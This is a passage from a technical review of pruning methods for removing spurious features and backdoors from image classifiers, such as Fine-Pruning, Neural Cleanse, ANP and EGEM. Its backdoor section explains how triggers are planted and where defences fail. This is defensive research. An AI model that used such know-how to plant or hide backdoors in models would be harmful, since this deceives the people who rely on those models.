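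None of the methods recovered much from noise or blur, and LAT made both worse. Blur isn't correlated with any label, so this result doesn't show that diffuse spurious features can't be removed. Blur also destroys detail that no change to the activations is likely to restore. LAT did best on planted watermarks but was one of the most damaging methods on skin-lesion images with natural artifacts, where exact pairs don't exist and Zaigrajew and colleagues had to pair images at random. Removing the LAT directions from DINOv2 lowered accuracy on images without the artifact by about 10 points, compared with 1.6 for the SVM.

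*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) directly tested pruning on both localized and diffuse features, with discouraging results. The researchers trained a VGG-16 to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. Without retraining, they then pruned 40 of the 512 units in its last hidden layer, all with labels matching rulers, band-aids, red skin and similar features. To test the pruned model, they pasted rulers and band-aids cropped from real pictures onto clean ones, or tinted the whole picture red.

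Pruning only slightly reduced the network's sensitivity to the planted artifacts. Only retraining with artifacts added to the training images reduced it strongly. The experiment did not include a control network with 40 random units removed, but a control matters less when the improvement is so small. Kauffmann and colleagues had far more success pruning five channels, but they pruned channels in an early layer and apparently refitted the last layer, so the type of feature is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

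The red tint also shows why diffuse features are hard to plant. The researchers replaced each pixel with 70% of its original colour plus 30% of a fixed pink, which reduces every difference between pixels by 30%, including those within the lesion. Uneven colour is one sign of melanoma, so the tint changes a core feature along with the spurious one. The network had used red skin as evidence against melanoma, so more red should have helped it with the other lesions, but accuracy on them still fell by over 20% after pruning. *From What to How* (2025) added red to similar images for a CLIP-based classifier, and accuracy changed as expected, falling from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanoma and rising from 68.1% to 82.8% on the rest.

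A word in the corner of a photograph doesn't alter the object and looks much the same every time, so a few units may be enough to detect it. By contrast, the water behind a duck varies between pictures, surrounds the bird and shares colours and textures with its feathers. Researchers can still make pairs of images that differ only in background by pasting the same cut-out bird onto two backgrounds, as the construction of Waterbirds allows. They can't make such pairs for the bird's own texture, because changing the texture also changes the object.

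## Evidence from pruning backdoored networks

A *backdoor* is a shortcut that someone deliberately plants in a classifier. The attacker adds a pattern, the *trigger*, to some of the training images and usually changes their labels to a chosen *target class*. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class. Researchers usually report *attack success*, the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is present, and *clean accuracy*, the accuracy on images without the trigger.

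*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a user who pays another company to train a network and suspects that it contains a backdoor. The user can test the network on clean images but doesn't know the trigger, and retraining from scratch would cost too much. Two earlier findings suggested pruning as a solution. Research on compression had shown that networks can lose many units without losing accuracy, and work on backdoors had found that triggers activate units that are otherwise *dormant*, outputting zero on clean images. The user could therefore look for the backdoor's units without seeing the trigger. Units linked to a natural shortcut can't be found this way, because the spurious feature appears in ordinary images too. This may be why pruning became popular earlier as a defence against backdoors. *Fine-Pruning* appeared two years before Ghorbani and Zou's repair of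 a face classifier.

### Removing dormant units

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer. They run clean images through the network, record each unit's average activation, and remove units one by one, starting with the least active. They stop when accuracy on clean images falls below a set limit. Pruning has roughly three phases. They first remove units that respond to neither clean images nor the trigger, and nothing changes. They then remove units that respond only to the trigger, and attack success falls. Finally, they remove units that the network needs for clean images, and clean accuracy falls.

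They tested three networks: a face recogniser with a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a recogniser of spoken digits with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a sticky note. Attack success fell sharply only after they removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units. Many of those units were idle, so this range is a poor estimate of the share that carried the backdoor. The table gives attack success under each treatment. *Fine-tuning* here means briefly retraining the network on clean images.

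| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

Pruning alone reduced clean accuracy by about 4%. With fine-tuning afterwards, clean accuracy stayed the same for faces, fell by 0.2 points for digits and rose by 2.4 points for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, which makes that backdoor harder to remove.

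Fine-tuning alone serves as a control for the effect of pruning. It was enough on the face recognition network, so pruning added nothing there, but pruning made a large difference on the other two networks. Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on clean images barely changes the weights of units that are dormant on those images, so a backdoor that relies on such units stays in place.

Pruning dormant units fails when the trigger shares units with normal features. For one such network that recognises spoken digits, reducing attack success to 13% by pruning alone lowered clean accuracy by 55%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still worked, because clean inputs activate the shared units, so retraining can change them. Units that mix a natural shortcut with core features pose the same difficulty, so success at removing dormant units is weak evidence that pruning would work on them.

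### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, first work out what the trigger looks like. For each class t, they search for a pattern Δ and a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that change a clean image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

They choose the two to minimise the following quantity over a set of clean images:

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, weighted by λ, which keeps the altered area small. In a backdoored network, the target class usually needs a much smaller alteration than the other classes. Wang and colleagues therefore flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

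A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can make pairs of images that differ only in the trigger. The defender ranks units by the difference in their activation within the pairs, which is the contrast score applied to matched images, and removes the highest-ranked units until the reconstructed trigger stops working.

Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor attack still worked when they kept only the top-ranked 1% of units in the second-to-last layer and zeroed the rest. Yet on a traffic-sign classifier they had to remove about 30% of the layer to stop the attack, because lower-ranked units could also carry the signal. The set of units that can sustain a shortcut may therefore be much smaller than the set one has to remove. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, by contrast, 20 units were nearly enough to recognise a ski resort, and removing the same 20 nearly destroyed that ability.

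The choice of layer also matters. Pruning a face recogniser's second-to-last layer, which has only 160 units, reduced attack success to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to heavy mixing of normal and backdoor units. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead removed the backdoor from all four networks with this type of attack and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each.

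Two further face recognisers contained another type of backdoor, and their reconstructed triggers looked quite different from the real ones. Removing 30% of the units from one of them lowered the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the real trigger's at 87.3%. Someone who chooses units by pasting one watermark onto photographs could likewise remove the response to that watermark but not to others. Retraining worked better than pruning on these two networks. When Wang and colleagues retrained with the reconstructed trigger added to correctly labelled images, the real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks.

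### Finding units that are too sensitive

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for backdoor units without reconstructing a trigger. They found that small changes to a network's weights can set off a backdoor. When they changed the weights and biases of every unit by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors, backdoored networks made more errors than normal ones. Most of these errors assigned images to the target class, even though no image contained the trigger. They attribute this to the changes activating units that are normally dormant on clean images.

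Their method, ANP, gives each unit a mask value between 0 and 1 and learns all the values together. Let w be the weights, b the biases, m the masks and L the loss on clean images. The objective is

min over m of [ α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

The inner maximum finds the most damaging changes, δ for the weights and ξ for the biases, with each value between −ε and ε. The outer minimum finds masks that keep the loss low with and without these changes. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on the loss with the changes, and ε to 0.4. The changes can then raise a unit's weights to 1.4 times their normal values if its mask is 1, but to only 0.4 times if its mask is 0, so lowering the mask of a sensitive unit limits the damage it can do. Finally, they prune units with a mask below 0.2 and restore the rest to full strength. They keep the biases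 of pruned units to avoid further reducing clean accuracy, and they do no retraining.

The search for damaging changes improves the choice of units. Without it, pruning more than 5% of the units still removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell markedly because some of those units were needed to classify clean inputs. Removing more units doesn't always give a better result. Against an attack called Blend, Wu and Wang removed 233 units and reduced attack success to 0.5%. A more thorough search with the same ε removed 296 units but left attack success at 31%, apparently because so many units had become sensitive that the method could no longer identify the right ones to prune.

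Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, need no images at all. A trigger may cover only 3 × 3 pixels, so a channel that detects it has to turn a small change in the input into a large change in its activation. The largest possible ratio between the two is the channel's *Lipschitz constant*. For channel k in layer l, it is at most

‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

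where ‖wₖ‖ measures the size of the channel's own weights and σ(Wᵢ) is the most that layer i can stretch its input. The σ factors are the same for every channel in a layer, so ranking the channels requires only their own weights. Zheng and colleagues remove every channel whose value exceeds the layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. They set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in more classes. Whatever the distribution, at most 1/(1 + u²) of the values can lie that far above their mean, so the rule can remove no more than 10% of a layer at u = 3 and 4% at u = 5.

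| Defence and test | Units removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, traffic signs, second-to-last layer | about 30% of the layer | 97.4% to nearly 0% | 96.5% to about 91.5% |
| *Neural Cleanse*, four networks, last convolutional layer | at most 8% of the layer | 97–100% to under 1% | falls by under 0.8 points |
| ANP, CIFAR-10, Blend attack | 233 of 4,810 (4.8%) | 100% to 0.5% | 94.8% to 93.4% |
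| Lipschitz pruning, CIFAR-10, average of seven attacks | at most 10% of each layer | 98.7% to 2.8% | 94.0% to 93.4% |
| Lipschitz pruning, Tiny ImageNet, average of seven attacks | at most 4% of each layer | 97.5% to 1.9% | 63.4% to 62.4% |

These results are better than those of most attempts to prune planted text or watermarks, and the last three rows involve no known trigger or retraining. But the clean accuracies are averages over all classes, so they could hide a complete loss of accuracy on one class.

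### How the defences fare in later tests

Most of these figures come from the researchers who proposed each method, and tests by other researchers are less favourable. When Zheng and colleagues ran the older defences on Tiny ImageNet, attacks still succeeded an average of 47.2% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 17.6% after ANP. One attack, which slightly warps the image, still succeeded 87.0% of the time after ANP. Wang and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced accuracy on their traffic-sign network.

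Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, conclude from two comparative benchmarks that defences based on fine-tuning have generally outperformed pruning, whose results vary widely between attacks. Fine-tuning loses more effectiveness when clean images are scarce. Dunnett and colleagues propose a pruning method that learns two opposite masks, one that removes the backdoor's units and one that keeps them but removes units needed for normal images. A third set of learned values marks units that both tasks share and protects them from either mask. They report that the method outperforms earlier pruning defences and is competitive with the best fine-tuning ones. Protecting shared units departs from the older idea that each unit belongs either to the backdoor or to the normal task.

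Two other recent papers also report poor results for pruning. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how much an unknown trigger changes the network's activations and uses the estimate to choose which units to prune. Pruning alone left attack success at 69.9% for one attack on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% for another on traffic signs. Fine-tuning after pruning preserved accuracy but often revived the backdoor, in one case raising attack success to 100%. Pruning had probably left part of the backdoor in units that fine-tuning then strengthened. The paper promotes a rival method based on retraining, so the version of pruning it tests may not be the best available.

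*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Fine-Pruning to networks that locate objects in a scene. For three of these networks, attack success fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds so high that ordinary detection had collapsed. Against one family of attacks, pruning increased attack success.

Attack success can fall without the network recovering its accuracy. If a trigger makes a network classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the pruned network classifies them all as warning signs instead, attack success falls from 100% to zero while accuracy on stop signs with the trigger stays at zero. Dunnett and colleagues note that restoring the correct answers remains a problem for fine-tuning defences. Steering disparity, which measures how much accuracy on marked images a repair recovers, would reveal this failure.

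### How far a trigger resembles a natural shortcut

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing in the data itself distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, leaving the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The altered pictures look plausible, and someone could have collected a similar dataset by accident. An attacker may not even need to alter the training data, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

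A defence that works without knowing the trigger has to assume something about it. Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in all the defences they review, for example that the trigger is small, or that images containing it stand out in the network's activations. Each defence can fail when its assumption is false. Whether pruning results for backdoors carry over to natural shortcuts therefore depends on whether those shortcuts satisfy the same assumptions.

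Fine-Pruning depends on the feature being absent from the user's images. The tag unit in the earlier example has an average activation of 0.6 when one image in five has the tag. A unit that detects horses' legs, with an activation of 2.0 on one image in twenty and zero on the rest, averages only 0.1, so Fine-Pruning would remove it before the tag unit. A unit that responds only to tags might have a low average too, but so would the units for any rare class. If the tag helps the network recognise horses in the validation images, removing the tag unit also lowers validation accuracy, which is Fine-Pruning's signal to stop. Methods that prune units unused on clean data can avoid these problems only if the clean images don't contain the shortcut.

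ANP and Lipschitz pruning rely on the network being unusually sensitive to the feature. Backdoors tend to create this sensitivity because attackers mislabel the images that carry the trigger. If a picture of a ship carries a trigger and the label "aeroplane", the network can fit the label only by letting the trigger outweigh the ship. A natural shortcut, such as the tag in the horse images, seldom has to outweigh the object because both indicate the correct label.

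Khaddaj and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. When they also changed the labels of those images, accuracy on test images with the trigger fell from about 87% to 13% in one experiment and 11% in another. When they put the trigger only on images in the target class, keeping the correct labels and altering nothing else, accuracy fell only to 72%. This smaller drop is closer to the partial losses that natural shortcuts cause, such as the drop from 96.5% to 72.9% for waterbirds on land.

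Backdoors with correct labels, known as *clean-label* attacks, are the closest match to a natural shortcut. Wu and Wang tested six attacks, two of them clean-label. After pruning, one of these two had the highest success rate of the six, at 4.0%, and the other had the lowest, at 0.3%. Zheng and colleagues found that a clean-label attack had the narrowest range of workable pruning thresholds, possibly because its channels were less sensitive than those of other backdoors. But the clean-label attacks in both studies succeeded more than 84% of the time before pruning, so they were much stronger than most natural shortcuts.

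Khaddaj and colleagues base their own defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with a feature, such as its margin for the labelled class, when k training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. They estimated it by training 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one experiment, removing the 10% of training images that looked most suspicious and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%. In another, the trigger was so common that one more example made no difference. Its strength was close to zero, and they had to use smaller random subsets to make it stand out. A common natural shortcut could escape detection in the same way. In Waterbirds, where 95% of training images have a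 matching background, one more waterbird on water probably teaches the network almost nothing new.

Artificial triggers also differ in that they are not part of what defines any class, so a network can stop responding to one without losing anything useful. For the class "tennis ball", a search for the smallest alteration that produces that answer would probably find something like a ball, and pruning the units that respond to it would leave the network unable to recognise tennis balls. *Neural Cleanse* can also flag classes that contain no backdoor. It flagged 23 of these on one face recogniser, and Wang and colleagues describe them as more vulnerable than the rest. A person still has to decide whether the feature it finds for such a class is spurious.

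Backdoor results give some hope for pruning natural shortcuts that cover much of an image. Lipschitz pruning reduced the success of the warping attack, which has no fixed mark in one place, from 99.7% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10, and ANP removed Blend, which mixes a random pattern into the image. So although pruning skin-lesion units did little against a red tint over the whole picture, covering a large part of the image doesn't by itself make a feature impossible to prune. Natural backgrounds may be harder to prune partly because the network has learned to use them alongside the object instead of in its place.

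## Pruning without having seen the artifact

Someone who downloads a trained network is often in the same position as the user in *Fine-Pruning*, with only clean images to test it on. But the flaw may come from an accident in the training data instead of an attack, so it may lack the extreme sensitivity that ANP and Lipschitz pruning look for. In an example from Linhardt and colleagues, a third party trains a network on pictures in which horses often come with a copyright tag, and the user has only a much smaller set without tags. The network classifies these correctly and its heatmaps highlight the horses, so the user approves every explanation. The explanations are correct, because the network does rely on the horse when there is no tag. But in use, it labels a cat with a tag as a horse.

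Most repair methods can't be used on an artifact that hasn't been seen. The method of Anders and colleagues must first detect and model the artifact, and last-layer retraining on balanced groups needs images that contain it. Kauffmann and colleagues found that shortcuts are widespread in networks trained without labels. Many other models are built on these networks, so the shortcuts may affect many classifiers at once.

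### Preserving explanations while reducing sensitivity

Linhardt and colleagues call their solution *explanation-guided exposure minimization* (EGEM). Let R(x) be the relevance scores that explain the network's answer on image x. EGEM looks for new weights that minimise, on average over the approved images,

‖R_new(x) − R_old(x)‖² + Ω

The first term preserves the explanations that the user has approved. The second, Ω, measures how strongly the new network would respond to changes in its input, including changes that never occur in the user's images.

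This problem is too hard to solve directly, because each explanation may itself take several passes through the network. Linhardt and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and assume that the relevance passing between unit i and unit j of the next layer has the form

Rᵢⱼ = aᵢ · ρ(wᵢⱼ) · dⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and dⱼ reflects how much the output depends on unit j. The function ρ increases with the weight and is zero when the weight is zero. LRP and Integrated Gradients both fit this form if we treat dⱼ as constant while the weight changes.

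Each connection can then be solved on its own. In the simplest case ρ(w) is just w. Writing w′ for the new weight and E for the average over the approved images, the quantity to minimise is

E[(a·w′·d − a·w·d)²] + λ·E[(w′·d)²] = (w′ − w)²·E[a²d²] + λ·w′²·E[d²]

where λ sets the strength of pruning. The penalty doesn't contain a, so it applies even to units that the user's images never activate. For such a unit the first term is zero whatever the new weight is, and the penalty pushes the weight to zero. In general, setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives

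w′ = w · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λ·E[d²])

If a and d are independent, E[d²] cancels, and every weight leaving the unit shrinks by the same factor:

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

This has the same effect as multiplying the unit's activation by c, so EGEM amounts to soft pruning. With λ = 1, a unit with E[a²] = 9 keeps 90% of its output, while one with E[a²] = 0.01 keeps about 1%. For a convolutional channel, Linhardt and colleagues sum the activations over all positions before computing the factor. The derivation is only approximate for most convolutional layers.

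EGEM uses explanations only to decide which images to include, not in its final formula. In the main experiments, the researchers counted every correctly classified clean image as approved. In effect, EGEM weakens units that are rarely or only slightly active on the user's images, whereas Fine-Pruning would remove them. EGEM doesn't check whether the classifier uses a unit, so a very active unit with no influence on the answer also survives, though this does no harm.

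### A unit that responds to both horse and tag

EGEM fails when a unit that detects horses' legs also responds to the tag. The unit is active on clean horses, so its factor is close to 1 and the tag's signal passes through almost unchanged. PCA-EGEM addresses this by applying the same rule to mixtures of units. It finds the principal components of a layer's activations on the user's images and computes, for each component uₖ,

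hₖ = uₖ · (a − ā) and cₖ = E[hₖ²] / (E[hₖ²] + λ)

where ā is the vector of average activations. It then multiplies each hₖ by its factor and converts the result back to units:

new a = ā + c₁·h₁·u₁ + c₂·h₂·u₂ + …

Suppose a layer has two units. On half of the clean images both have an activation of 3, and on the other half both have 7. Each unit has E[a²] = 29, so with λ = 1 EGEM keeps 97% of its output. The component in which the two units rise and fall together has a variance of 8 and keeps 89%. The component in which one rises while the other falls has a variance of zero, and PCA-EGEM removes it completely. How much of the tag's signal survives depends on which components it uses:

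| Change due to the tag, units 1 and 2 | After EGEM | After PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | +1.93 and −1.93 | 0 and 0 |
| +2 and 0 | +1.93 and 0 | +0.89 and +0.89 |
| +2 and +2 | +1.93 and +1.93 | +1.78 and +1.78 |

PCA-EGEM removes the tag's effect when that effect differs from the ordinary variation between clean images. If the tag changes the units the same way a clearer view of a horse would, neither method can do much.

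PCA-EGEM also avoids the zeroing problem described at the start of the report. Because h measures the distance from the average, a fully pruned component returns to its average on the user's images instead of to zero. In that example, the tag unit had an activation of 0.5 on every ordinary image and 1.0 on tagged ones. With λ = 1, EGEM multiplies the unit's output by 0.2, which lowers its contribution to the horse logit on ordinary images from 1.5 to 0.3 and makes the network misclassify the ordinary horse. The unit does not vary on clean images, so PCA-EGEM fixes it at 0.5, which keeps the ordinary horse correctly classified and removes the tag's effect.

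Neuhaus and colleagues used principal components in the opposite way. They looked for spurious features among the components that varied *most*, because their images contained those features. The user's images contain no tags, so high variance suggests a component carries a legitimate feature.

### Tests on clean and marked images

Linhardt and colleagues simulated the user's situation on six tasks. They refined each network using 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images where there were too few. They then compared its accuracy on clean and fully marked test images.

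| Task | Artifact (share of its class's training images) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Three-pixel corner mark on the digit 8 (70%) | EGEM and PCA-EGEM leave almost no gap between clean and marked images |
| ISIC, eight diagnoses | Coloured patch on ordinary moles (1.5%) | Only PCA-EGEM gains more than 10 points on marked images |
| ImageNet, carton against crate, envelope or packet (three tasks) | Watermark and web address on cartons (43.8%) | PCA-EGEM is the most robust, except on marked images in the envelope task |
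| ImageNet, mountain bike against tandem | Grey frame on mountain bikes (2.8%) | No method improves accuracy on marked images |

They compared EGEM and PCA-EGEM with four baselines. One was the original network, which is also what a user would have after applying a method that corrects only the artifacts it detects. *Ridge* fits a new last layer to the clean images and their labels, as in last-layer retraining, and *Retrain* fine-tunes the whole network on the same data. *RGEM* adjusts the last layer to reproduce the original network's outputs while keeping the weights small.

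On MNIST, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every digit had the mark. All the refined networks stayed within 4% of the original network's clean accuracy on both clean and marked digits. Even Ridge and Retrain therefore removed most of this shortcut without seeing the mark.

The skin lesions were harder, and no method completely removed the effect of the patch. PCA-EGEM gained its 10 points while keeping clean accuracy. Retrain raised clean accuracy but left accuracy on marked images almost unchanged. Further training on images without a feature does little to change the network's response to that feature.

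Part of PCA-EGEM's advantage probably comes from changing many layers. The solution that Linhardt and colleagues derive for RGEM also shrinks the last layer's weights along principal directions, by a factor of the same form as cₖ. RGEM differs mainly in that it doesn't subtract the average activation and changes only the last layer. The skin-lesion patches and the mountain bike frames were both clearest near the input, so RGEM can correct for them only late in the network.

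On the mountain bikes, the frame had only a small effect before refinement, and refinement lost more accuracy than it recovered. The ImageNet results are imprecise because each task has only 100 test photographs plus their mirror images. No baseline applies the same amount of soft pruning to random units, so the experiments don't show how much the choice of units contributed.

Linhardt and colleagues argue that EGEM and PCA-EGEM, unlike retraining, can't introduce new shortcuts because they only reduce sensitivity. This is true of each layer's response to its input, but not necessarily of the whole network, because weakening a unit that suppresses another makes the second more active.

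### Choosing how strongly to prune

The user can measure how much a repair lowers clean accuracy but not how much of the shortcut it removes. Linhardt and colleagues therefore use a rule that needs only clean images. They try a range of pruning strengths and keep the strongest one that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by at most 5% relative to the original network. They call this allowance the *slack*.

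To avoid searching for a separate λ in each layer, they limit the average factor c in layer l of L to

τ = 1 − (1 − α)·(l − 1)/(L − 1)

and vary only α. With five layers and α = 0.2, the limits are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first layer is therefore left alone, and pruning becomes stronger towards the output. This may have held the methods back on the skin lesions and mountain bikes, where the artifact was clearest near the input.

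As the slack increases, the accuracy gap between clean and marked images typically closes first, and then accuracy falls on both. A user without marked images sees only the loss of clean accuracy. At 5% slack, PCA-EGEM lost about 4% of accuracy on MNIST, although zero slack would have removed the shortcut without any loss. Reducing the slack to 1% changed accuracy on marked images little on average but weakened the repair on the carton tasks. The best value differed between the three carton tasks, even though they all used the same artifacts. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the other classes lose important features at different pruning strengths. They recommend a slack of 1% to 5%, with lower values for small samples, but have no way to find the best value for a new network.

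Having a few marked images doesn't solve the problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs using validation sets with only two images in each minority group. Getting one more of those images right raises a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over four groups by 12.5. One uncorrected network, trained to detect cancer in tissue images, averaged 75.0% over the four validation groups but 55.3% on a large test set. Some repairs did better with error-prone automatic group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mostly to unreliable selection on such small validation sets.

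The number of clean images matters too. Linhardt and colleagues repeated their tests with 25 to 700 images per class. Small samples usually still improved accuracy on marked images, but they tended to lower accuracy on clean ones because they didn't show all the features the network needed. Retrain depended most on sample size. On MNIST, it needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy on marked digits, while the other methods needed only 25.

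A larger sample can also cause PCA-EGEM to prune less of the shortcut. Packets often have printing on them, for example, so pictures of packets may activate some of the same components as the watermark. The more of these pictures the user has, the less PCA-EGEM prunes those components. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that this explains the weaker results on the packet task at 1% slack.

### Blur, missing parts and colour

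All these artifacts add something to the image. To test other kinds of spurious feature, Linhardt and colleagues returned to MNIST and replaced the corner mark with blur, a colour shift or the removal of the lower part of the digit. EGEM worked on the corner mark but lowered accuracy in the other three cases, while PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high in all four.

They explain the difference by how many units each feature affects. If Δ is the change in a layer's activations when the feature is added to an image, they compute

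sparsity = ‖Δ‖₂ / ‖Δ‖₁

the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the sum of absolute changes. It equals 1 if only one unit changes and 0.1 if 100 units change equally. The corner mark had the highest sparsity of the four, which supports their suggestion that individual units are a good basis for pruning only when a feature affects few of them.

### Faces and film reviews

In the remaining tests, the researchers changed the types of shortcut and network. One classifier detected blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with 93% accuracy. To imitate a user who checks explanations, the researchers kept 200 correctly classified images per class where at least 75% of the relevance fell on the area where hair usually appears. They looked for what had changed only after refinement.

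The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, probably because few of the men in the training data were blond. PCA-EGEM weakened this effect. The network then recognised more of the blond people who were men, had goatees or wore neckties, while its overall recall (the share of blond people it found) hardly changed. Covering the bottom of each picture had a similar effect on the original network, which supports the collar explanation. But groups that gained recall often lost precision, meaning that a larger share of the people labelled blond were not blond. For those groups, the repair may partly have made the network more likely to answer "blond".

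For text, Linhardt and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ended 25% of the positive training reviews with the same sentence, which describes the review as an "unrefined opinion". They then refined the attention layers with 2,000 reviews that lacked the sentence.

| Network | Ordinary reviews | Sentence added to every review |
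|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| After PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

PCA-EGEM reduced the gap between the two sets of reviews from 42.4 points to 1.3, but it also lowered the score on ordinary reviews by 2.3 points. The shortcut is unusual, however, because the model splits "unrefined" into pieces, including "fine", which it already associated with praise. When the researchers left "unrefined" out of the sentence, the model didn't learn the shortcut.

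### Rare features that the network needs

The main objection to this approach is that a feature can be missing from the user's images because it is rare, even though the network needs it. The pruning factor can't distinguish a rare core feature from an unseen artifact. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1:

| Share of the user's images with the feature | E[a²] | Output kept |
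|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 47% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 1% |

The slack rule offers little protection. If 1% of images depend on this unit and the network gets all of them wrong after pruning, clean accuracy falls by about one point, well within a 5% slack. The network could misclassify every image in a group that makes up nearly 5% of the images without breaking the rule.

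On CelebA, pruning reduced recall of blond hair for people wearing hats and in blurry pictures. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the original network relied on weaker clues, such as lipstick and make-up, when the hair was hard to see. Such pictures were probably too rare among the approved images to protect those clues from pruning. Make-up isn't part of having blond hair, so the pruned feature was spurious, though useful. The loss of clean accuracy with small samples is better evidence that pruning also removes core features.

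Linhardt and colleagues suggest comparing the original and refined networks' answers during use, which would at least show where pruning has changed an answer. They also suggest using a better basis than principal components. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* groups directions by their relevance to the answer, not just by how much the activations vary. In a test with watermarks on a quarter of the images from classes similar to cartons, subtracting the excess contribution of one such group raised accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer on watermarked images. Finding that group required images with the watermark, but the paper proposes pruning *irrelevant* groups to guard against unknown shortcuts. A core feature could still look irrelevant if it rarely appears in the user's images.

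### Generating the missing images

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) describes a newer method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds images to the training data instead of pruning. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If adding a tag to a picture of a cat makes the classifier predict "horse", the teacher judges that the picture still shows a cat. CFKD then adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "cat" and retrains the classifier.

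The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which is already the kind of classifier a user would want. People also improved the classifier when they acted as teachers on a simple task with coloured squares. On the same task, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the gain came from the teacher's judgements and not just from having more pictures.

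CFKD also has a better way than the slack rule to decide when the repair has worked. It uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of altered validation pictures in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This share is low while the classifier still depends on the tag, even if no one has labelled the tags.

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with other repairs on networks trained with 800 images, or about 1,200 for the ovarian follicles. In the balanced versions below, 98% of the images in each class had the value of the spurious feature paired with that class. In the one-sided version, only one of the two classes was skewed. The figures are accuracies averaged over the four groups.

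| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Removing the artifact's direction | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces with watermark, balanced | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, balanced | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, balanced | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 75.4% |
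| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest average in six of their nine tests. On the one-sided tissue data, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had only eight images per group, except on the follicles. The comparison also isn't independent evidence, since Delzer and Bender are both authors of the 2025 paper and many of the figures in the two papers are identical.

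CFKD requires far more work than EGEM, which uses a single scaling factor per unit. In this comparison, CFKD required training an image generator, making four altered versions of every picture and having the teacher judge them all. The result also depends on the generator. When Bender and colleagues used three older generators on the tissue images, accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell. The method is also harder to apply with many classes, because there are more possible changes from one class to another.

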